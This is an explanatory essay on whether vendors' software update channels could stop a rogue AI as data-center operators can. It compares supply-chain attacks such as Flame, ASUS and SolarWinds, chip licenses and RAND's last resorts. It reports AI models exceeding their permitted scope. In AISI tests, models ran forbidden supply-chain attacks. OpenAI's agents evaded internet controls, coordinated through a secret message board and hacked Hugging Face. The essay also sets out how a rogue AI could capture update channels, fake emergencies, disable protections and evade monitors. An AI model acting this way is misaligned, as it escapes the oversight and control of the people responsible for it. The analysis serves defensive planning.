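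The operators of Flame, spyware discovered in May 2012, forged a certificate that made their software appear to come from Microsoft. They did not need to steal Microsoft's signing key or break into its update servers. One of Microsoft's licensing services issued certificates using an outdated method of computing fingerprints, and the attackers exploited a weakness in that method. An infected PC could then pose as a Windows Update server to other PCs on its local network and send them Flame as an update.

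The security company Kaspersky first estimated that Flame had infected about 1,000 computers, mostly in the Middle East, then raised its estimate to more than 10,000 after examining some of Flame's control servers. Both figures cover all Flame infections, and the false updates may have caused only some of them. Microsoft stopped trusting the certificates involved and changed Windows Update to accept only certificates reserved for Windows Update.

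The computer manufacturer ASUS supplied many of its PCs with Live Update, a program that downloaded new drivers and firmware. Between June and November 2018, attackers used Live Update and ASUS's own servers to distribute a malicious version of the program that carried a genuine ASUS signature. Kaspersky, which disclosed the attack in March 2019, found that more than 57,000 of its customers had installed this version and estimated that the worldwide total might exceed a million.

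The attackers seem to have targeted very few of these computers. Kaspersky found a list of about 600 network hardware addresses inside the malicious program, which downloaded further malware only on a PC with one of those addresses. ASUS released a clean version with additional checks, as well as a tool for finding affected PCs.

A more recent case involved Notepad++, a free text editor for Windows. In February 2026 its developer, Don Ho, confirmed that attackers had broken into the company that hosted the program's website. From June 2025 they redirected selected users' update requests to malicious files. The updater did not check signatures thoroughly enough to reject the files, and Ho has since strengthened it. Several researchers linked the attack to the Chinese government. Kaspersky saw attempts against about a dozen of its customers' computers, but the total is unknown.

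| Case | What the attackers misused | Known or estimated devices | How long it lasted before discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flame | A forged Microsoft certificate | More than 10,000 infections by all methods | At least two years |
| ASUS | ASUS's update servers and signature | 57,000 known; perhaps more than 1 million | About seven months |
| Notepad++ | A hosting company's servers and a weak signature check | About a dozen known | About six months |

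Outsiders helped expose all three attacks. Owners were unlikely to notice them, because the updates seemed to come from the usual source and their computers kept working.

Nobody is publicly known to have captured the main system update channel of Apple, Google or Microsoft. The Flame malware came closest, but it could impersonate Windows Update only where it had already infected a machine on the local network. An attacker with Microsoft's own update servers and signing key could reach PCs everywhere.

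### Protecting signing keys

Companies usually keep important signing keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs files without releasing the key. An attacker who breaks into the computer connected to the module cannot copy the key, but may still be able to send the module a malicious file to sign.

In the 2020 attack on the software company SolarWinds, the attackers inserted their code into a program while SolarWinds was building it. The company then signed the program as usual, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. Even perfect protection of the signing key would not have stopped the attack, because SolarWinds applied the signature itself.

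A company can require several people to approve each release. If an attacker had a 10% chance of taking over any one approver's account, and these chances were independent, the chance of taking over three accounts would be 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. In practice, the approvers probably use the same login system, so the chances are not independent. If an attacker has a 5% chance of capturing that system, adding approvers cannot bring the risk below 5%.

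The approvers also need a reliable way to check what they are approving. For example, two teams could build the release from the same source code on separate computers. If the results are identical, an attacker could have tampered with the release only by altering both computers or hiding something in the source code.

Public logs make it harder to send a malicious version to a few people in secret. The vendor records the fingerprint of every release in a list that it can add to but cannot rewrite without detection. Each new version of the list includes a fingerprint calculated from all the previous entries, so anyone who has kept an older version can check that those entries have not changed. Google publishes such a log for the system software on Pixel phones. Apple publishes one for the software on the servers that process some of its customers' AI requests, and iPhones will not send requests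 to a server whose software is not in the log.

A log works best when devices reject any release that is missing from it. Otherwise, an attacker can leave the malicious release out of the log. A logged release can still be harmful. The log gives outsiders something to examine, but they may need weeks to find well-hidden malicious code.

In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge login credentials and read email at about 22 organizations, including US government departments. The US Cyber Safety Review Board reported in 2024 that Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key, which the company had created in 2016 and should already have retired. Microsoft has since moved such keys into hardware security modules. The stolen key could not sign Windows updates, but the case shows that even a large vendor can lose a valuable key without noticing.

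Replacing a stolen key could be slow. No update can change the root public key in an iPhone's chip, for example. Vendors reduce this danger by rarely using their root keys and signing everyday releases with other keys that they can replace. But even when Microsoft replaced its old Secure Boot certificates, which it had years to plan for, some PCs did not receive the new ones.

### Devices with their protection disabled

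A sound update channel can still fail on a device where malware or an attacker has turned off the software that acts on the vendor's instructions. The Conficker worm did this to Windows PCs in 2008, and criminals still try to disable antivirus programs before doing anything else. Tamper Protection in Microsoft Defender stops other programs from changing Defender's main settings, but attackers can sometimes get around it by using a flawed driver to enter the kernel.

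Memory integrity makes this harder by allowing only trusted code and drivers to run in the Windows kernel. Microsoft began turning it on automatically on eligible PCs in October 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Windows memory integrity switches on automatically for eligible devices in October 2026* (2026), Microsoft leaves it off where someone has already disabled it. This respects the owner's choice, but presumably also leaves it off if malware disabled it.

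Some of the PCs without this protection will be able to run large AI models. In 2022 Microsoft explained to gamers how to improve performance by turning off memory integrity, according to Mynavi News' *Windows 11に新セキュリティ機能、設定によってはアプリが起動できなくなる可能性* (2026). Gamers are also the home users most likely to own a powerful graphics card.

A vendor can tell that protection has been disabled mainly because the device stops connecting to its servers. This is how CrowdStrike could tell that many of its sensors had stopped working. But a PC that is switched off also stops connecting, and malware that controls a PC could send false reports that the protection is still working.

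Windows Baseline Protection could make false reports easier to detect. It checks eight protections, including Secure Boot and memory integrity, and a PC fails if any of them is missing. It can give apps a signed result that a remote server can verify. The evidence comes from the PC's security chip, which measures the system from startup, according to Clubic's *Vos applications Windows 11 pourront bientôt refuser de démarrer*. Microsoft is testing the feature and plans a general release in 2027.

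App developers will decide what happens to a PC that fails the checks. A bank, for instance, could refuse to let it log in. This resembles an expiring permission, since a PC that sends no proof that it is protected does not pass. Such a refusal would not stop an AI model that runs locally and needs nothing from the bank. None of the eight checks covers antivirus software, so a PC on which malware had disabled Defender might still pass.

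The owner of such a PC can scan it from outside Windows, where the malware is not running, using Defender's offline mode. The owner can also erase the disk and reinstall Windows. Quick machine recovery would probably not help, because it runs automatically only when Windows fails to start, and a rogue AI would have reason to keep the PC working.

### What a capable AI changes

Ordinary malware mostly follows instructions that someone wrote in advance. A capable AI could study the PC it was on, look for new flaws and change its approach when something failed. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that in the company's own tests, its model GPT-6 Astra found several flaws in a hardened operating system and combined them to gain full control from an ordinary user account. Vendors therefore cannot count on an AI staying within the rights its user gave it.

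The AI might also attack the companies that supply software. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that GPT-6 Astra completed supply-chain attacks outside the permitted scope in 29.2% of simulated runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. However, Astra's cyber safeguards were switched off, and it may have recognized the simulation.

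In another test, AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy with stronger defenses and no planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the network's research systems in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

A vendor's signing system should be harder to capture than Zero Energy. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human defenders were watching the network. A mistake in the network's setup also gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended. The Windows machines lacked the virtualization-based security that memory integrity depends on, because it did not work well in the simulation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reported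 that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result does not show an AI could evade a capable security team. But the centre also noted that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one.

People can run open-weight models without a company's supervision. AISI found in 2026 that two leading open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap persists, open models could reach Astra's level in the first half of 2027, although the first to do so would probably be too large for most home computers.

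### Is the channel an AI's best target?

A central update channel could be an extremely valuable target for an AI that wanted to spread. An AI that controlled the channel could send itself to hundreds of millions of devices with a trusted signature, instead of breaking into them one at a time, and could prevent the vendor from removing it. On this view, a rogue AI could also use any emergency power that a vendor prepares to stop such systems.

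The usual reply is that protected keys, several approvers, public logs and staged release make the channel hard to capture and any misuse visible. This is fairly convincing for a sudden attack on every device, because the AI would have to defeat several separate safeguards, and the vendor could stop the release if the update caused obvious trouble on the first few devices. It is less convincing for a quiet attack, because staged release reveals crashes but may not reveal code that does nothing at first. The malicious code in SolarWinds' software stayed inactive for up to two weeks.

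The safeguards also work only if people have time to use them. In an emergency, officials might press a vendor to skip the staged release or let one person approve the removal rule. An AI might fake such an emergency by imitating a senior official's voice. Vendors could decide in advance who must approve an urgent release and keep enough of those people on call.

Microsoft is also developing AI tools to write and test fixes for Windows, with people still reviewing the code. A model could then deliberately insert a flaw without breaking into the update channel, and reviewers would have to find the flaw among a growing number of legitimate changes.

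An emergency power to delete AI systems would add little to what someone who captured the channel could already do. Apple and Microsoft can install almost any software on their customers' devices, and whoever controlled their channels could do the same. The danger would increase more if the power used a new route that was faster and had fewer checks. Vendors could limit this danger by sending urgent removals as rules that can delete programs but not install them, although CrowdStrike's rule file stopped millions of PCs without containing any code.

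An AI whose only goal was to survive would probably have easier options than capturing a vendor's signing system. It could turn off protection on the PCs where it was already running, or move to devices outside the vendors' reach. Even a vendor's suspicion that someone had captured the channel might help the AI, because the vendor would probably stop all releases, including the order to remove the AI, while it investigated. A spare signing key on a separate, offline system would let the vendor resume releases sooner, if devices already trusted that key.

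## Comparing the two kinds of control

A data center operator also relies on software that can fail and staff who can make mistakes, but as a last resort the operator can cut the power, which the vendors cannot do to consumers' devices. This helps only if the operator knows when to do it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents spent days attacking another company before OpenAI realized that its own models were responsible.

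### Four features of AI hardware

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) names four features that help governments control AI through its hardware. People can detect the hardware, count it and deny others access to it, and few firms supply it. Data, algorithms and trained models are harder to control because anyone can easily copy them once they are public. The paper is mainly about data centers, but the same four features can be used to assess vendors' control over consumer devices.

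A large AI data center is hard to hide because it can cover several football fields and use as much electricity as tens of thousands of American homes. Sastry and colleagues concede that someone could hide one underground or inside another industrial site, and that finding the building does not reveal which models run there. The operator can learn more from network traffic, without reading its customers' data. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) point out in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* that computers serving a model to the public constantly exchange data with the internet, while computers training a model usually read data stored on site.

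A single copy of a model needs much less hardware, so Sastry and colleagues expect it to be extremely difficult to find every computer that runs one. Vendors have the same problem on home PCs.

On the second feature, Sastry and colleagues argue that whoever has a chip can generally stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. The operator has the chips in a data center, but a home PC is in its owner's hands, and Microsoft has only the control that the software gives it. Apple's control over an iPhone comes closer to physical possession, because the owner has almost no way around the phone's checks.

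The computing power in a data center is easy to work out, because the operator has an inventory of its chips and the manufacturer publishes each chip's speed and memory. Apple, Google and Microsoft count active devices, but a cheap laptop and a powerful gaming PC each count as one, so the totals are a poor guide to how much computing power a rogue AI could use.

The two kinds of control look most alike in how few firms hold them. Nvidia designs more than 90% of the graphics chips in data centers, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines TSMC needs to do so. Apple, Google and Microsoft similarly dominate operating systems. But the chip companies' position matters mainly before a sale, when a government can restrict who gets the chips, while the operating system vendors keep their influence over devices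 for years after the sale.

Sastry and colleagues doubt that any single actor could control most of the phones and other personal devices that run AI, because the devices are so decentralized. This doubt seems overstated for phones, since Apple signs the software for every iPhone, no matter who owns it. It is more justified for PCs, which are also more likely to hold a capable model.

### Speed, proof and harm to bystanders

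Three further differences matter in an emergency. The first is speed. Once an operator has decided to stop an AI system, cutting the power at one site, including backup batteries and generators, should take minutes or hours. A vendor can send a removal rule almost as quickly, but devices receive it only when they connect, and some never will.

An operator can also prove that the machines have stopped, because the site's electricity use falls to almost nothing and an inspector can walk through the building. A vendor has to rely on reports from the devices, which malware can fake. Neither method shows that the AI is gone, since it may have copied its weights elsewhere beforehand.

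Cutting a data center's power can harm bystanders more than a vendor's removal rule. Most data centers that run AI also do other work, so a power cut could take down online shops or a hospital's records. Operators can often avoid this by stopping only the computers one customer is using. A vendor can delete one program and leave the rest of the PC working, but a false alarm or a faulty rule could affect millions of people who had nothing to do with the AI.

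| | AI in one data center | AI on dispersed hardware under vendor control |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting it | The building is easy to find; the model requires monitoring | Difficult; lawful copies look the same |
| Denying access | Operator can cut the network or power | Vendor can withdraw software permission; many owners can override it |
| Counting the hardware | Exact | Approximate number of devices |
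| Number of firms | One operator; few chip makers | Three main vendors |
| Speed | Minutes or hours | A day or two for many devices; never for some |
| Proof that it has stopped | Electricity meters and inspection | Reports from the devices |
| Harm to bystanders | Other customers at the site | False alarms and faulty updates |

### Ten thousand chips and 47,000 gaming PCs

Suppose a rogue AI is using 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 data-center chips at one site. Sastry and colleagues give the H100's peak speed as 990 trillion operations per second, where an operation is a simple calculation such as an addition. Together the chips can perform

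10,000 × 990 trillion = 9.9 million trillion

operations per second. A server with eight H100s uses 10.2 kilowatts, so the 1,250 servers use 12.75 megawatts, not counting the cooling.

To match this on home computers, the AI would need a large number of gaming PCs. Nvidia's specifications rate the RTX 5090 gaming card at about 210 trillion operations per second at the same precision. The number of PCs is therefore

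9.9 million trillion ÷ 210 trillion ≈ 47,000.

Few people own one, and if the average card were a fifth as fast, the AI would need about 236,000 PCs.

The data center's operator can stop the AI's programs, then disconnect the servers from the network, then cut the power. If the operator left one server running, the AI would keep 0.08% of its computing power.

Microsoft would have to use a removal rule on the 47,000 gaming PCs. At the rates assumed in the earlier worked example, the rule would clean 69% of them in the first week. The remaining 14,500 or so would together have as much peak computing power as 3,100 H100s. About 10,900 PCs would remain even after repeated rounds.

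| | Data center | Gaming PCs |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | 1,250 servers | 47,000 PCs |
| Locations | 1 | Up to 47,000 |
| Electricity | 12.75 megawatts, plus cooling | About 27 megawatts for the graphics cards, spread over many homes |
| Who can cut the power | The operator | Each owner |
| Computing power left after the first attempt | None, if the operator cuts all power | 31% |

This comparison overstates what the PCs could do together, because home connections are far too slow to make them work as one machine. In 2023 the US government set reporting rules for large AI clusters whose chips exchange more than 100 gigabits per second. A home connection of 100 megabits per second is a thousand times slower. One server with eight H100s has 640 GB of memory, enough to hold a trillion-parameter model with 525 GB of weights. Holding the same weights would take 17 RTX 5090 cards, probably in 17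 homes, and each card would have to wait for data from the others.

The slow connections matter much less for a model that fits on one card, since each PC can run its own copy. If Microsoft removed 69% of the copies, that might stop an AI that needed all 47,000 PCs to do anything dangerous. But an AI that needed only one PC could start again from any of the 14,500 copies left.

### The case that vendor powers are comparable

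One argument that vendor control could match data center control is that AI companies rent computers from many operators, and a capable AI could spread across several of them. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* says "There's no single plug to pull." *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a finding that public cloud companies offer graphics chips in 30 countries. A government might have to persuade dozens of operators under foreign law to act, but to reach most of the world's phones and PCs it would need only three companies, Apple, Google and Microsoft, all of them American.

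The vendors also use their channels often. Microsoft updates Windows at least once a month, so it knows how PCs respond and would quickly notice if the channel stopped working. Data center operators regularly shut down servers for maintenance, but probably few have practiced shutting down a large AI system that is trying to keep running.

The vendors don't have to know where a device is. A PC in a locked room in another country contacts Microsoft automatically and downloads the new rules, whereas police would need to find the room and get permission to enter it.

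This argument is convincing about how easily a response could be organized. If an AI had spread to a thousand data centers and a million home PCs, dealing with the home PCs might well require contacting fewer companies. The argument is much less useful for judging what would happen on each machine after those companies were contacted.

### The case that they are not

A vendor's order depends on the device's software to carry it out, so an AI that controls the operating system can block it. A data center operator who uses software to stop an AI has the same problem, but can instead cut the power, which does not depend on the computer's software.

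The owner of a gaming PC can also refuse or fail to act, because they may not believe the warning, may want to keep the AI, or may never read the message. A data center operator that receives a lawful order has staff to carry it out, and could lose its license to do business and a great deal of money if it refuses.

Some hardware is out of reach for all three vendors, including Linux PCs and the TV boxes in the BADBOX 2.0 botnet. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit to their proposals for AI hardware, which could not reliably reach the few machines needed to run a small number of copies of a small model. They recommend excluding consumer hardware from such measures in any case, to protect privacy and avoid concentrating too much power.

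The case against treating the two kinds of control as comparable is stronger for an AI that can take over a PC and start again from a few copies. The vendors' powers could be enough against a less capable AI, or one that needs many machines at once. Apple's control of iPhones would come closest to a data center operator's control, because an AI would first have to break Apple's protections, but iPhones can run only small models.

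### Noticing: the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models on its own systems, with some of their safeguards reduced. The models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into OpenAI's research systems and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. An unreleased research model did most of this, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

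Hugging Face dates the attack to July 9 through 13 (Fortune, 2026), though some other accounts date its start to July 11. The AI took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed, but the rest gradually gave it access. Two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, later examined how the agents had used a secret messaging board to coordinate the attack, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

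OpenAI found out from the victim. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, gives the sequence:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 9 | The attack begins, by Hugging Face's account |
| July 13 | The attack ends |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that autonomous AI agents have attacked it; OpenAI contacts the company about possible effects |
| July 19 | OpenAI discovers the break-in on its own systems and begins canceling stolen login credentials |
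| July 20 | OpenAI asks Hugging Face to cancel other credentials and realizes that its own models carried out the attack |

OpenAI therefore identified its models as the attackers 11 days after the attack began and a week after it ended. It could presumably have shut them down at any point, but it did not know it needed to. There had been earlier signs. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents were already communicating with one another in May through Artifactory, a system for storing software, and they caused an outage there in early July.

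OpenAI has since added an AI monitor that reads its models' written reasoning and alerts staff if an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. The staff must then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is plausible, but it is easier to design a monitor to catch an attack that has already been studied than a new one.

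Such a monitor may miss many attacks. Axios reports that Anthropic ran its monitor ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitor caught eight attacks in all ten runs and missed 20 in every run.

A rogue AI would be even harder to notice on home computers. OpenAI can read its models' reasoning, but nobody normally monitors a model on a private PC. A vendor would probably learn about a rogue AI as OpenAI did, from someone the AI had attacked. By then the AI could have been copying itself for 11 days, and it could continue for another week if the vendor needed that long to reach most PCs.

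### RAND's three last resorts

Governments might consider much more drastic measures if an AI had spread worldwide and threatened human survival. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND study, examines three such measures that the United States could in theory take alone and at short notice. It does not assess the vendors' update channels or local measures such as cutting the power to data centers.

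The first option is to explode nuclear weapons in space. Each explosion would produce an electromagnetic pulse that could damage electronics on the ground. The pulse peaks at 50,000 volts per meter, enough to put 500 volts across an antenna one centimeter long. But a windowless building with metal sides weakens the pulse tenfold. Nobody can know the effect on real equipment without setting off such a pulse.

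One explosion produces a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometers. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometers of land, so covering a tenth of it would take

15 million ÷ 100,000 = 150

explosions, with pauses in between for the atmosphere to recover. Other nuclear powers might think they were under attack and retaliate. The pulses would also wreck power grids that people needed to fight the AI, while large data centers might be among the better-shielded targets.

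The second option is to shut down the internet, to prevent the AI from spreading and coordinating its copies. Vermeer considers three ways of doing so:

- The largest network companies could stop announcing the routes that tell other networks where to send data. Most of these companies are probably outside the United States.
- Officials could disable the 13 root servers, which stand at the top of the system that translates web addresses into numbers. Nine of the 12 organizations that run them have their headquarters in the US. Most lookups would fail after about a day, but an AI could use the numbers directly.
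- People could physically disconnect undersea cables and the exchanges where networks meet. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but many other routes would survive.

A shutdown would at best contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from each computer and organize this without the internet.

The third option is to use other AI programs against the rogue AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from computer to computer and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer" AI would break into infected computers and delete the rogue AI. Vermeer considers such tools more likely to work than the other options, especially because the hunter could use whole data centers. But they remain speculative, and a program capable enough to defeat a rogue AI might itself escape control.

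Vendor update channels compare well with these options:

| Option | Effect on the AI | Main obstacle | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulse | Might destroy its hardware | Shielding; the number of weapons needed | Wrecked power grids; possible nuclear war |
| Internet shutdown | Slows its spread | Many alternative routes and foreign companies | Loss of services that depend on the internet |
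| AI tools | Might starve or delete it | Unproven; people might lose control of them | Unknown |
| Vendor update channels | Deletes or blocks it on devices that obey | Devices out of reach; the AI may disable protection | False alarms and faulty updates |

A vendor's removal rule would do much the same job as the hunter/killer AI without having to break into computers or copy itself, and vendors already know how to withdraw a bad rule. But the hunter/killer AI could reach devices outside the vendors' channels and adapt if the rogue AI changed.

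The vendors' channels also need the internet, so shutting it down first would cut the vendors off from the devices officials were trying to clean. Vermeer suggests using AI tools before an internet shutdown and keeping the electromagnetic pulse for last. A vendor's removal order would also have to come before the shutdown.

This comparison may overstate the vendors' control, because Vermeer assumes an AI that is already deeply embedded in important systems, and such an AI might have taken control of an update channel too. He concludes that none of the three options is likely to be reliable, that governments should make plans with one another before a crisis, and that prevention matters most. Vendor controls would give officials a less destructive option to try first, but they do not change those conclusions.

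### Licenses built into AI chips

Vermeer left hardware-based options for future work. The main proposal of this kind is a license built into the chip itself, which would give AI hardware an expiring permission. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that run only with a valid license, according to Axios. Sastry and colleagues describe a similar scheme, and Gomes adds that it could work offline. It would operate as follows:

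1. A small security processor on the chip stores a signed license with an end date.
2. The processor checks the license locally, so the chip can work without a connection.
3. Before the license ends, a regulator decides whether to renew it, and the chip's manufacturer supplies the new one over the internet or by physical delivery.
4. If no renewal arrives, the chip stops or slows down.

The license would stay with the chip wherever it went. In December 2025 the US Justice Department said it had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's AI chips. Smugglers could still sell a licensed chip, but the buyer would have to renew the license or defeat the security processor.

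A license would also work without anyone finding the data center, but someone would still have to notice a problem before refusing to renew it. In July 2026, a regulator would have had no more reason than OpenAI to refuse a renewal.

The designers also have to decide what happens when a license expires. Gomes would restrict what the chip can do instead of shutting it off at once, so that a missed renewal does not suddenly stop a hospital's systems. This is sensible for enforcing ordinary rules, but a rogue AI would keep running, only more slowly.

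Sastry and colleagues call such mechanisms highly speculative and warn that criminals, or an AI, could misuse them to disable other people's computers. Ball (2025) objects more strongly in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that on-chip controls would amount to a security weakness required by law, and at worst would let the government watch everything that people compute. He cites as a precedent the Chinese hackers who got into American telephone networks, at least partly through the wiretapping access that US law requires.

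The danger of surveillance depends on the design, since a chip that only checks a signature and a date doesn't have to report what it is computing. The security problem is harder to avoid, because anyone who gained control of the licensing system could let every license lapse. Requiring several organizations to approve changes would reduce this danger, but it would also slow down a refusal to renew licenses in an emergency.

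Chips that companies have already sold are a bigger gap. Most have no such processor, and they will keep working for years. Gomes accepts this gap because it is temporary, since the share of unlicensed hardware will shrink as companies buy new chips. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year and all new chips had licenses, the unlicensed share would fall to 50% after one year, 25% after two and 12.5% after three.

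This argument works better for limiting the most advanced AI projects than for stopping a rogue AI. The unlicensed share would fall to an eighth in three years, but the amount of unlicensed computing power would stay the same until owners retired the old chips. A rogue AI could run as many copies on those chips as before, and the copies might get better as small models improve.

The proposals also leave out gaming cards and other consumer hardware. Ball warns that controls on data-center chips could push people who want to avoid the controls toward home computers, where the vendors' powers are weakest. A government could extend licenses to gaming cards, and it would have to persuade only the few companies that design them. But it would also be asking millions of people to accept that a regulator could turn off part of their computer, and the cards already in their homes would still not need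 a license.
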